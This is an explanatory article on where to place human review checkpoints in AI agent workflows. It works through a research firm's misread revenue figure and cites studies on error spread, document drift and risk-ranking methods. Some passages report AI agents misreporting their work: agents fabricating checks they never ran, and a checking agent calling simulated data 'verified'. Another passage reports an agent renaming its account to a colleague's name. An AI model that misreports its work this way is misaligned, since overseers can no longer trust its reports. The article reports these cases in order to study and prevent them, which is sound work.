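# Where to Place Human Review in AI Workflows

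## What a review checkpoint is

Human review of AI work means that a person examines what an AI system has done, or is about to do, while there is still time to change it. When a system only answers questions, the obvious place for review is the answer itself. Many AI systems now carry out a task as a workflow, a series of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Some of these systems are agents, which use a language model to decide what to do and then call software tools to do it, for instance to search a database or send an email. A person can review such a workflow at several points, and the choice of point determines which errors they can see and how much finished work they must throw away when they find one.

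A checkpoint is a defined point at which work stops, or at which someone can stop it, until a person has reviewed it.

An investment research firm might have a four-step workflow in which an AI extracts figures from a company's filings (the accounts it must publish), calculates the changes since the previous year, drafts a report, and emails it to a client. Suppose the company's revenue rose 3.5%, from $398 million last year to $412 million this year. The AI reads one column too far across and records last year's revenue as $358 million, the figure from the year before that. The second step correctly calculates the change from this wrong figure and gets 15.1%. The draft then describes rapid growth, and the client receives it. The workflow has run without crashing, and $358 million is a plausible revenue figure.

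### The five parts of a checkpoint

Whoever builds the workflow has to decide where the checkpoint sits among the steps, what triggers it, what evidence the reviewer sees, what the reviewer is allowed to do, and what happens next. Saying only that "a person checks it" leaves most of the design open.

The simplest trigger sends every case to human review. A Gartner article that ITmedia (2026) published in Japanese lists more selective ones: the system is uncertain, the subject is sensitive, the agent tries to exceed its permissions, the impact exceeds a set threshold, or the case falls into a fixed sample. Selective triggers save time but can miss the cases that most need review. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines an invoice workflow on n8n, a platform where people build automations by linking blocks on a screen. A language model extracts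 the amounts, and ordinary code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it. But the automatic checks look mainly for malformed, duplicate or inconsistent output and do not fully compare the extracted amount with the invoice itself, so a wrong but plausible amount, such as $358 million, could pass without human review.

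The evidence shown to the reviewer matters just as much. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes an approval feature that shows the reviewer which tool the AI has selected and with what parameters. For the research firm's last step, that would mean the email tool, the client's address and the message. The reviewer could spot a wrong address, but couldn't check the revenue figure unless the builder also showed them the filing.

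The reviewer in n8n can approve or deny. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, lets the reviewer approve an action, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or directly answer a question from the agent. At the research firm, the useful options would be to approve the table of figures, edit it, send it back to the extraction step with a comment, or stop the report.

Builders tend to think least about what happens after the review. If the analyst corrects 358 to 398 in the finished report, somebody or something still has to recompute the 15.1% and rewrite the sentence about rapid growth. The workflow also needs a plan for when the reviewer doesn't respond. Tang and colleagues describe a publishing workflow that publishes approved items, sends rejected ones to a separate handling step, and escalates unanswered requests to a manager. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*,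 a 2026 handbook, suggests asking again, aborting, or proceeding with a safe default. For a client report, the only safe default is to hold it, because sending it without a response would bypass the review.

A step is a review checkpoint only if the reviewer can still change the outcome. Otherwise, it is a notification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into those the agent simply performs, those it performs while notifying the user, and those for which it must wait. It puts sending email in the second group, describing such actions as recoverable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Anthropic's view is clearly the better one for the research firm, because an analyst who learns at 10:05 that the report was sent at 10:04 is too late to review it. Notifying the user does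 work for a file edit that they can undo.

### Plans, handoffs, actions and finished work

In a plan review, a person reads what the AI intends to do before it does it. At the research firm, the plan would be a short list of the filings to read, the years to compare and the figures to extract. The reviewer could catch a plan to use the wrong subsidiary's accounts, but not the column slip, because it has not happened yet. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a plan listing the files involved, the side effects and a way to verify each step. The agent cannot go on to the next stage until the user has approved the plan in words.

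The same coding workflow requires approval of the specification before the agent writes the plan. This is a handoff check, a review of one step's result before the next step uses it. The most natural place for one at the research firm would be between extraction and computation. The analyst would see the extracted table and the filing side by side on screen, and could see that 358 is in the wrong column.

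An approval prompt is narrower, since it asks a person to allow or refuse one action. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the AI agent OpenClaw, quotes one user who had reduced their part in an outreach campaign to a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". Another user ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

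A final check is a review of the finished output only. At the research firm, it would happen after drafting and before sending, at the same point as the approval prompt, so the two are easy to confuse. The approval prompt is for checking the action (whether the client and attachment are right), which takes seconds. Checking the content in a final check takes as long as reading the report. If a firm mistakes the prompt for a final check, nobody checks the 15.1% figure. Even a careful final reader sees that figure in a fluent paragraph, two steps away from the filing that contradicts it.

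The firm could also review a sample of the reports it has already sent to clients. Strictly speaking, this isn't a checkpoint, because no report is held until the review is done. The reviewer can send a correction and fix the extraction step for future reports, which may be quite valuable, but the client already has the bad report. Sampling can also supplement a selective trigger. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes teams that use a second language model to score each output. Experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which gives them some chance of catching mistakes that the scoring model rated highly.

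### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when work waits for their decision, as it does at a handoff check or an approval prompt. n8n describes this as the AI performing the task while people control the final decisions. A person is "on the loop" when the work continues while they watch and they can intervene, like an analyst who follows the four steps on a screen with a stop button.

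People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move from the first arrangement towards the second as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions towards more active monitoring. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting include a slow or hanging agent (17%) as well as missing context and corrections (32%), so not every interruption catches an error. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may just be people changing that setting.

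Watching works poorly in a short workflow because the email may go out before anyone has opened the filing. Both arrangements are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, says this becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable.

### Catch rate and false rejection

Two measures describe how well review works at a checkpoint. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer detects. A false rejection occurs when the reviewer rejects or changes correct work. Suppose the research firm's analyst checks 1,000 extracted figures, of which 50 are wrong. The catch rate is the share of those 50 that the analyst detects, and each of the other 950 that the analyst rejects or changes is a false rejection.

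| | Analyst rejects or alters | Analyst approves | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Figure is wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Figure is right | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false rejection rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. When errors are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a reviewer. The analyst made the right call on 961 figures out of 1,000, but an analyst who approved everything unread would have been right on 950.

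False rejections also cause problems. If the analyst sends a correct figure back, the extraction step repeats work needlessly, and if the analyst overwrites it, the new number may be wrong. Even if all 30 catches are properly corrected, between 20 and 39 wrong figures still reach the computation step.

The firm cannot calculate its catch rate from its own records. They show 49 rejections and 951 approvals, but the 20 missed errors look the same as the 931 correct approvals. To measure the catch rate, someone has to recheck the figures independently, or insert known errors beforehand and count how many the analyst finds.

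### How common human gates are

Human approval steps are rare in the automations that people share publicly. Tang and colleagues collected 6,003 public n8n templates that include a language model. They followed the connections from each language-model block for up to six steps to see whether its output could reach an outside service such as email or a database. They found a human approval step on such a path in 167 templates (2.78%). In 2,509 (41.80%), the output passed through automatic logic but no human approval, and in 1,592 (26.52%) it reached the service without either. Another 1,363 had no detected path to an outside action, and 372 had no language-model step that the method could trace. Excluding those two groups, 167 of 4,268 templates (3.9%) had a human approval step.

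These templates are design files, and the researchers did not observe any of the workflows running. They counted a template as human-gated only if it had an approval block or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". A word like "review" or "manual" was not enough. This strict rule could easily miss a template that leaves a reply in the drafts folder for a person to send. Public templates may also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and a company that adopts one can add its own approval. However, a single human-gated path was enough to count a whole template as human-gated, which pushes the figure up. The 2.78% is decent evidence of what builders put into shared examples, but weak evidence of what companies run.

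Pan and colleagues asked the builders of working systems and got very different results. Between April and November 2025, they received 306 survey responses, kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed agents, 68% run at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% at most four. These shares rest on 60 answers because every question was optional. The question was how many steps can run until "user input" is required. A user could be another program, though few were, and the input could be a new instruction or a review.

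Their other headline figure, that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, needs more caution. It comes from 31 answers to a question that let people tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people probe a system for weaknesses, so about 23 teams use human evaluation of some kind. The question did not ask which method teams relied on most, and a tick does not mean that a person sees each output before it takes effect. The interviews are more informative. In one case, engineers decide whether to carry out an agent's recommendations, and some systems used by outside customers require human approval at critical steps. The researchers acknowledge that their sample leans towards their own professional networks.

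In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That is an upper bound, because the classifying model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The figure of 73% of actions is consistent with 2.78% of templates, because a programmer who chats with an agent all afternoon generates hundreds of supervised actions, while a published template counts once however many people run it.

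Only 0.8% of those actions appeared irreversible. Reviewing only those actions can miss the step where a mistake happens. At the research firm, the irreversible action is the email, but the mistake happened three steps earlier, when the AI was only reading a table.

Reviewing everything is rarely possible either. Suppose the firm sends 200 reports a month, and for each one it takes 5 minutes to review the plan, 20 minutes to compare the extracted table with the filing, and 15 minutes to read the finished report properly. Doing all three for every report would take about 133 hours a month. If the firm has one analyst with 40 hours available, it has to choose which points in the workflow to review.

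## How early errors spread and how work drifts

A firm with 40 hours of review time needs to know how far an error will spread through the workflow. Some errors don't spread. If the AI misspells a product name in the draft, the client gets a report with one misspelled name. A misread revenue figure does much more damage, because the calculation, the draft and the email all depend on it.

### From a misread column to a misled client

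The simplest problem is that every extra step is another chance to go wrong. The example follows a single figure, but a real report might need 50 figures from the filing, and one figure taken from the wrong column is enough to spoil the report.

Contamination occurs when a workflow keeps a wrong item and reuses it. At the research firm, the $358 million stays in the extracted table, and later steps use the table instead of the filing. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers corrupted the stored memory of models from six providers. Average scores fell by between 18 points (Grok 4.3) and 32 points (Gemini 3 Flash). Out-of-date facts did the most damage for every provider, and conflicting facts the least. The scores come from an automatic proxy, so their exact size is uncertain, but the ranking of error types makes sense because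 a contradiction at least reveals a problem, while an out-of-date fact looks normal. The $358 million is an out-of-date fact, since it is a true figure from the wrong year.

Amplification occurs when one error causes further errors or greater harm in later steps. In the report, the incorrect $358 million figure produces a wrong growth rate, which produces a wrong description of the company. If the report only reprinted the figure in an appendix, that would be contamination with little amplification. *FoE* (2026), a study of long reasoning by language models, traced errors back to the earlier errors that caused them and found that fixing a later error without fixing its cause usually failed to prevent new ones. Similarly, if an analyst corrects the growth rate in the draft from 15.1% to 3.5% but leaves $358 million in the table, the next chart will use the wrong figure.

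Work drifts when it moves further and further from a stated reference, such as the user's goal, the source text or a policy. Suppose a client asks for a neutral summary, and the AI redrafts it four times, making it slightly livelier each time. The last version may read like a recommendation to buy, although no single redraft contains an obvious mistake. Without a stated reference, no one can tell drift from ordinary revision.

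Finally, a workflow can have external effects that nobody can undo. The firm can correct the table and rewrite the report, but it can't undo the client's having read the email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory could have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Retrying an action can also make things worse. If the research firm's workflow sent the email but lost the confirmation, a retry would send the client the wrong report again. In UndoBench, a benchmark the paper cites, simply retrying after a lost confirmation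 duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

### Loss of checkability

Errors also become harder to find as later steps transform them. In the extracted table, the analyst can compare $358 million with one line of the filing. After the calculation, the analyst sees 15.1%. Growth from $358 million to $412 million and growth from $398 million to $458 million both round to that rate, so the percentage alone doesn't reveal which figure is wrong. To check it, the analyst has to find both inputs and redo the division. After the drafting step, the analyst may see only that the company "grew rapidly", with no number to check.

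Checking the report for internal consistency doesn't help, because the growth rate follows from the table and the sentence follows from the growth rate. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), an experiment with a financial pipeline much like this one, the final reviewing agent had to make this check without access to the source documents. A builder can limit the loss by keeping the inputs and the page reference next to each calculated figure.

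### What 98% accuracy per step comes to

If each step is correct with probability *p*, errors at different steps are independent, and nobody repairs them, then the probability that all *n* steps are correct is *p*ⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, a four-step workflow is free of errors 92% of the time, and a 50-step workflow about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The 50-step runs average one error each (50 × 0.02), and 64% of them contain at least one.

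*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the task length at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level *s*. That length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), rounded up. The last column below uses *s* = 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Error-free runs, 4 steps | Error-free runs, 50 steps | Steps until fewer than half are error-free |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
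| 95% | 81.5% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 98% | 92.2% | 36.4% | 35 |
| 99% | 96.1% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 98.0% | 77.8% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95.1% | 693 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish without a mistake. Even with a better model, though, the table shows that a mistake becomes more likely as the workflow gets longer.

Real runs don't follow the formula very closely, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the firm's filings have clean tables and the AI makes no mistakes on them, but it makes a mistake in 4% of steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 2%, but 56% of 50-step runs are free of errors instead of 36%, because the errors are concentrated in the difficult filings.

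Agents also repair some of their errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that uses invented rates. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps without repairs, compared with about 60% if each step also has a 25% chance of repairing the contamination. The same paper cites measured rates for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4, which is now an old model. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall and 57.2% of the time after a failed attempt.

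Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after a wrong one, a ratio of 2.87. The higher rate adds errors only to runs that already contain one, so it doesn't change the share of error-free runs. Its effect on the total number of errors could also be small. If only the previous step mattered, the overall error rate would rise from 3.1% to about 3.3%. The ratio doesn't prove that one error caused the next, either. Error rates in the study rise as the reasoning gets longer, so a wrong step is more likely to have other difficult steps around it.

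### Models made worse by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this part of the study, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

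Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, the large models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 were still nearly perfect, but even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The task was otherwise the same, so its difficulty can't explain the drop. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

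Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking models to recheck their earlier work was much less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first but then reached the limit on how much text they could process, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Removing older turns from the history helped. This is safe for a running total, where only the latest total matters, but a report may depend on a definition from its first page.

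Self-conditioning is therefore probably a smaller problem for models that reason before answering, but contamination is not. The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even when the total it started from was wrong, so after one error a model could get every later turn right and still finish with the wrong total. Similarly, the research firm's calculation step gets the arithmetic right when it compares $412 million with $358 million, but the result is still wrong because of an earlier error.

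The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. The researchers read published descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, which can have other causes, and they acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

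### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by groups of language-model agents that divide a task among themselves. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of attempts to answer research questions. A system called Magentic-One produced 29 of the 88, and CaptainAgent produced 59. The other seven runs came from a mixed collection.

A separate copy of Anthropic's model Claude read the whole record of each run and filled in a 38-field form. Claude had to identify the earliest fault that led to the final failure, follow its effects, and note any evidence against it that appeared before the failure.

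In the 88 Who&When runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a check it had never made. Another 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped, a group that would include the $358 million. These errors tended to take longer than fabrications to produce a visible failure, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5.

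The study also recorded which processes were present in each run. A run could have several, and some of the study's names for these processes differ from those used here.

| Process | Name in the study | Runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---:|
| Contamination | Contamination | 74 |
| Loss of checkability (nearest match) | Observability debt | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | Repeated exposure | 38 |
| Drift | Drift | 36 |
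| Amplification | Cascade | 23 |
| External effects | External impact | 0 |

The zero reflects the choice of tasks. In 92 of the runs, no agent touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides no evidence about wrongly sent emails.

Agents often had evidence of an error before the failure but didn't act on it. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

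Noticing a problem didn't fix it either. An agent, tool or checker flagged something in 29 runs (31%), and a response followed in 34. None of the responses completely removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one. By the study's assessment, restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. For example, if the research firm's AI is instructed to read the wrong column, rerunning the extraction will produce $358 million again.

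These results call for caution, mainly because the study includes only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the $358 million figure and replaced it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the collection. Selecting only failures is therefore nearly enough to explain why no response removed the faulty state, and the study cannot show how often agents repair early errors.

The faults also appear early partly because the form asked for the earliest one. Many of the runs were short too. The CaptainAgent runs had a median of about nine steps, so 0.18 of the way through is roughly the second step. People had previously labeled the decisive mistake in each Who&When run, and Claude's choice matched theirs in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. That is some reassurance, but no person has checked a sample of Claude's annotations. Contrary evidence is also easier to recognize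 when one knows that the run failed.

In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and the software around the agents then supplied a final answer that no agent had written, so the agents had no later chance to correct themselves. The study is good evidence that failed runs often contain the information needed to catch the error, and that these agents were bad at using it. It is much weaker evidence about how often an early error ruins a run.

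### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured drift directly by comparing edited documents with the originals. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document. The model receives an editing instruction and then an instruction to reverse it. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, for 20 edits in all, and scored how much of the original content survived.

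None of the 19 models preserved everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% on average, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. The average loss was about 25% for these three models and 50% for all 19. Results varied greatly by document type. Seventeen models preserved Python code almost perfectly, while earnings statements were among the weaker areas. Longer documents also fared worse. GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9% in those ten times as long.

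Individual documents mostly deteriorated in jumps, even though the average scores declined steadily. A model would make several nearly perfect round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one, as did 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in two early edits therefore still knows little about whether the twentieth will be accurate.

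Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models' errors were mainly deletions, while the strongest models mainly introduced errors into content that stayed in place. Those errors are harder to catch. A reader may notice that a ledger has lost ten rows, but an altered amount in one row looks like any other amount.

The paper describes the errors as compounding, and damage does accumulate, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip. Ten independent losses of that size would leave 56%, but it actually kept 71.5%. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the gap, as with the firm's clean and messy filings. In longer tests, the loss slowed further but didn't stop, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60% after 100 edits.

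Every edit took place in a new session, so the models saw only the document as the last edit had left it. That makes the experiment a fairly clean test of what happens when a workflow passes on damaged work. It is also harsher than most office work, since nobody looked at the document between edits and the instructions called for extensive restructuring. Giving four GPT models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse, though the researchers say a better-designed system might do better. The percentages will date quickly. The version of GPT 4o in the test, from November 2024, kept only 14.7%, and GPT 5.4 followed just 16 months later.

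### Errors among several agents

Dividing work among agents creates more handoffs, but it also lets one agent check another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results. Decentralized agents discuss the task with each other, and hybrid teams have both a coordinator and some discussion between agents. The experiments used six sets of tasks and three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini-2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5).

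| Arrangement | Error amplification in the record of the run | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work independent agents' coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The average success rates in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for centralized teams. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers controlled for the other coordination measures.

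The rates of particular kinds of error are more useful to the research firm. Independent agents failed to use information established earlier in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for agents with a coordinator. The study also measured numerical drift, which it defines as accumulated calculation errors that put a figure more than 5% off. Those rates differed less, at 23.2% for independent agents and 18.3% for agents with a coordinator. A coordinator seems to be better at noticing missing information than wrong numbers.

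Whether centralized teams outperformed a single agent depended on the type of task. On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%, partly because several agents could research different aspects of a company at once. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, centralized teams scored 28.2% and a single agent scored 56.8%. The research firm's workflow includes both parallel and sequential work. Several agents could read different filings at the same time, but an agent needs the revenue figures to calculate the growth rate, and if it receives only the finished table, it can't tell that one of those figures came from the wrong column.

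## How to find the steps that carry the most risk

At the research firm, extraction errors spread through the report, drafting makes the most mistakes, and nobody can take back a sent email. To compare steps that are risky in such different ways, the firm can ask the same five questions about each one:

1. How likely is an error?
2. How bad would its result be?
3. How many later steps depend on this step's result?
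4. Can anyone undo the effect?
5. Will anyone be able to see the error later?

### Why the error rate is not enough

Suppose the AI makes a drafting error, such as a misspelled name or a clumsy sentence, in 20 reports out of 100, and an extraction error, taking a figure from the wrong column, in 3 out of 100. Drafting errors are almost seven times as common, but a misread figure does more damage, and the client is less likely to notice it than a misspelled name.

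*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in a group of travel-planning agents. One agent treated nightly lodging prices as the total for two nights. Later agents planned around the wrong price and checked the plan repeatedly. One check corrected the budget for food and activities, but not the lodging total.

The fourth question often concerns a different step from the one where the mistake occurred. For tasks in which an agent edits a database, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) strictly defines the decisive step as the first edit after which even the correct actions can no longer produce the correct database. At the research firm, the equivalent is sending the email, so a useful checkpoint for wrong figures must come between extraction and sending.

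### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have asked questions like these since at least 1949, when the US military issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis. The military's later standard, MIL-STD-1629A (1980), sets out a worksheet on which the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail, the effects on that part and on the whole system, how an operator would detect the failure, and how severe the worst outcome would be.

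In an AI workflow, the parts are the steps. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a starting list of 36 ways steps can fail, drawn from a review of 55 studies, including misread text, out-of-date memory, missing information from another agent and stopping too early. The firm can use the list to find failures it had not considered, but the list doesn't include how often each one happens.

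The best-known version of the method, which the car industry popularized, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The calculation is simple, but it can put risks in the wrong order. In this example, the scores and the estimates behind them are invented:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number | Expected loss per report |
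|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Slip in the wording | 3 ($100) | 9 (1 report in 5) | 4 (40% reach the client) | 108 | $8.00 |
| Report sent to the wrong client | 8 ($15,000) | 1 (1 report in 200) | 9 (90% reach a client) | 72 | $67.50 |

The risk priority number ranks the wording first, although the wrong address costs the firm more than eight times as much. The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 3 by an unspecified amount. Here, each error scored 8 costs 150 times as much as one scored 3, but multiplying the scores counts it as only 2.7 times as bad. The scores also understate the difference in frequency, which is 40 to 1, but by much less.

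Multiplying the scores also gives some very different risks the same number. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers. A severe but rare failure (10 × 2 × 3) gets 60, and so does a trivial one that is hard to detect (2 × 3 × 10). In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

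When failure data exist, the original military standard avoids part of the problem by multiplying estimated rates and probabilities instead of scores. The research firm can do the same with rough estimates in dollars and percentages. A guess of $15,000 may be wrong by a factor of two, but that is a much smaller error than treating a factor of 150 as a factor of 2.7.

### Critical control points

Food producers face a problem closer to the firm's, because contamination at one stage may or may not survive the next. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards under two United Nations agencies, describes a method called hazard analysis and critical control points. A critical control point is a step where control is possible and is essential to prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level.

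The 2003 revision of the Commission's *General Principles of Food Hygiene* includes a decision tree for finding these steps. For each hazard, the producer asks whether any control measure exists. If none does and safety requires control at that step, the producer has to change the process. A step designed specifically to remove the hazard is a critical control point. Any other step is a critical control point only if the hazard could reach an unacceptable level there and no later step will remove it.

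The same step can be critical for one hazard and not for another. Raw chicken may arrive at a factory carrying bacteria, but cooking kills them, so cooking is the critical control point for bacteria. If the chicken contains a drug residue that survives cooking, the residue has to be controlled at delivery or earlier.

At the research firm, a spelling checker that runs before sending removes most misspellings, so the firm doesn't need a person to look for them. But no later step removes the $358 million figure, so extraction is a critical control point for wrong figures.

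The comparison with food doesn't hold when the later step is another AI. Cooking works as a control because the producer knows which temperature kills the bacteria and can measure it. A drafting model might notice an odd figure, but the firm can't rely on it to do so. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually had evidence of the error but didn't act on it. The firm should count a later step as a control only after testing it. The decision tree also gives only a yes or no for each step, so a firm with six critical control points and time to review two still has to rank them.

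### Following seeded errors

Both methods depend on estimates, and the firm can measure some of them by seeding errors. It takes 40 old reports that it knows to be correct and makes a copy of the workflow with email switched off. In each extracted table, it replaces one revenue figure with the one from the next column. It then runs the later steps and records after each one whether the error remains, what it has become, and whether anything flagged it.

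Suppose 32 of the 40 drafts contain a wrong statement and no warning, five never use the figure, and three flag the inconsistency. The firm can then estimate that 80% of such errors would reach the client, and it knows which handoffs they passed through.

The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. If the firm replaces $398 million with $9, the drafting model will probably detect the error, and the test will make the workflow look safer than it is.

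*Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed agent runs, was built with this method. Each run replays a successful one exactly up to a chosen step, where an error is injected, and then continues from there. According to *ReCast* (2026), a run is kept only if the error turns success into failure. This makes the cause of each failure unusually certain, but it excludes errors that agents repaired and errors that made no difference. The firm has to keep those cases, because without the eight harmless ones it would conclude that 100% of the injected errors reach the client.

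*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test in reverse, starting with failed runs that contain several errors. A language model repairs an early error, and the agent's later reasoning is rerun to see whether a later error disappears. The drop in how often the later error occurs estimates how much the early error contributed to it. The results of all tool calls stay the same, so any change must come from the repair, but the test misses some effects. For example, if the repaired agent would have searched for a different company, it still receives the old search results.

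### Changing one step at a time

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used injected faults to compare steps at different positions in a workflow. The researchers first ran each workflow normally to get a final answer, *y*. They then introduced a fault at one step and reran all the later steps to get a new answer, *y*′. The fault could be a changed instruction, missing context from earlier steps or a wrong output. They sampled each kind of fault in proportion to how often an earlier study had found it, so wrong outputs made up about 53% of the faults.

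They measured the difference in accuracy between the two answers, Δ(*y*, *y*′), and averaged it over the faults:

vulnerability of step *n* = E[Δ(*y*, *y*′)]

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an answer might change even without a fault. To limit this variation, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first step. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps could often correct them. Steps that combined results from many earlier steps were also more vulnerable. The number of later steps that directly used a step's result had little or no relation to the damage caused by a fault in that step.

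That last finding complicates the third of the five questions. If five steps use a wrong figure, the error can spread in five ways, but each step is also a chance to expose it. The firm needs to know whether the error survives in the final result, which it can learn from its seeded errors. Each benchmark task also had a single final answer that was either right or wrong, whereas a client report can contain several wrong statements. The number of steps that use a figure therefore probably matters more for the firm than it did in this experiment.

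Ro and colleagues used their findings to set an order for checking steps on a limited budget: the last step, then the first, then the middle steps that combine the most inputs. This improved accuracy more than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget. However, the checks were automatic, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and now old. Stronger models may repair more of the faults.

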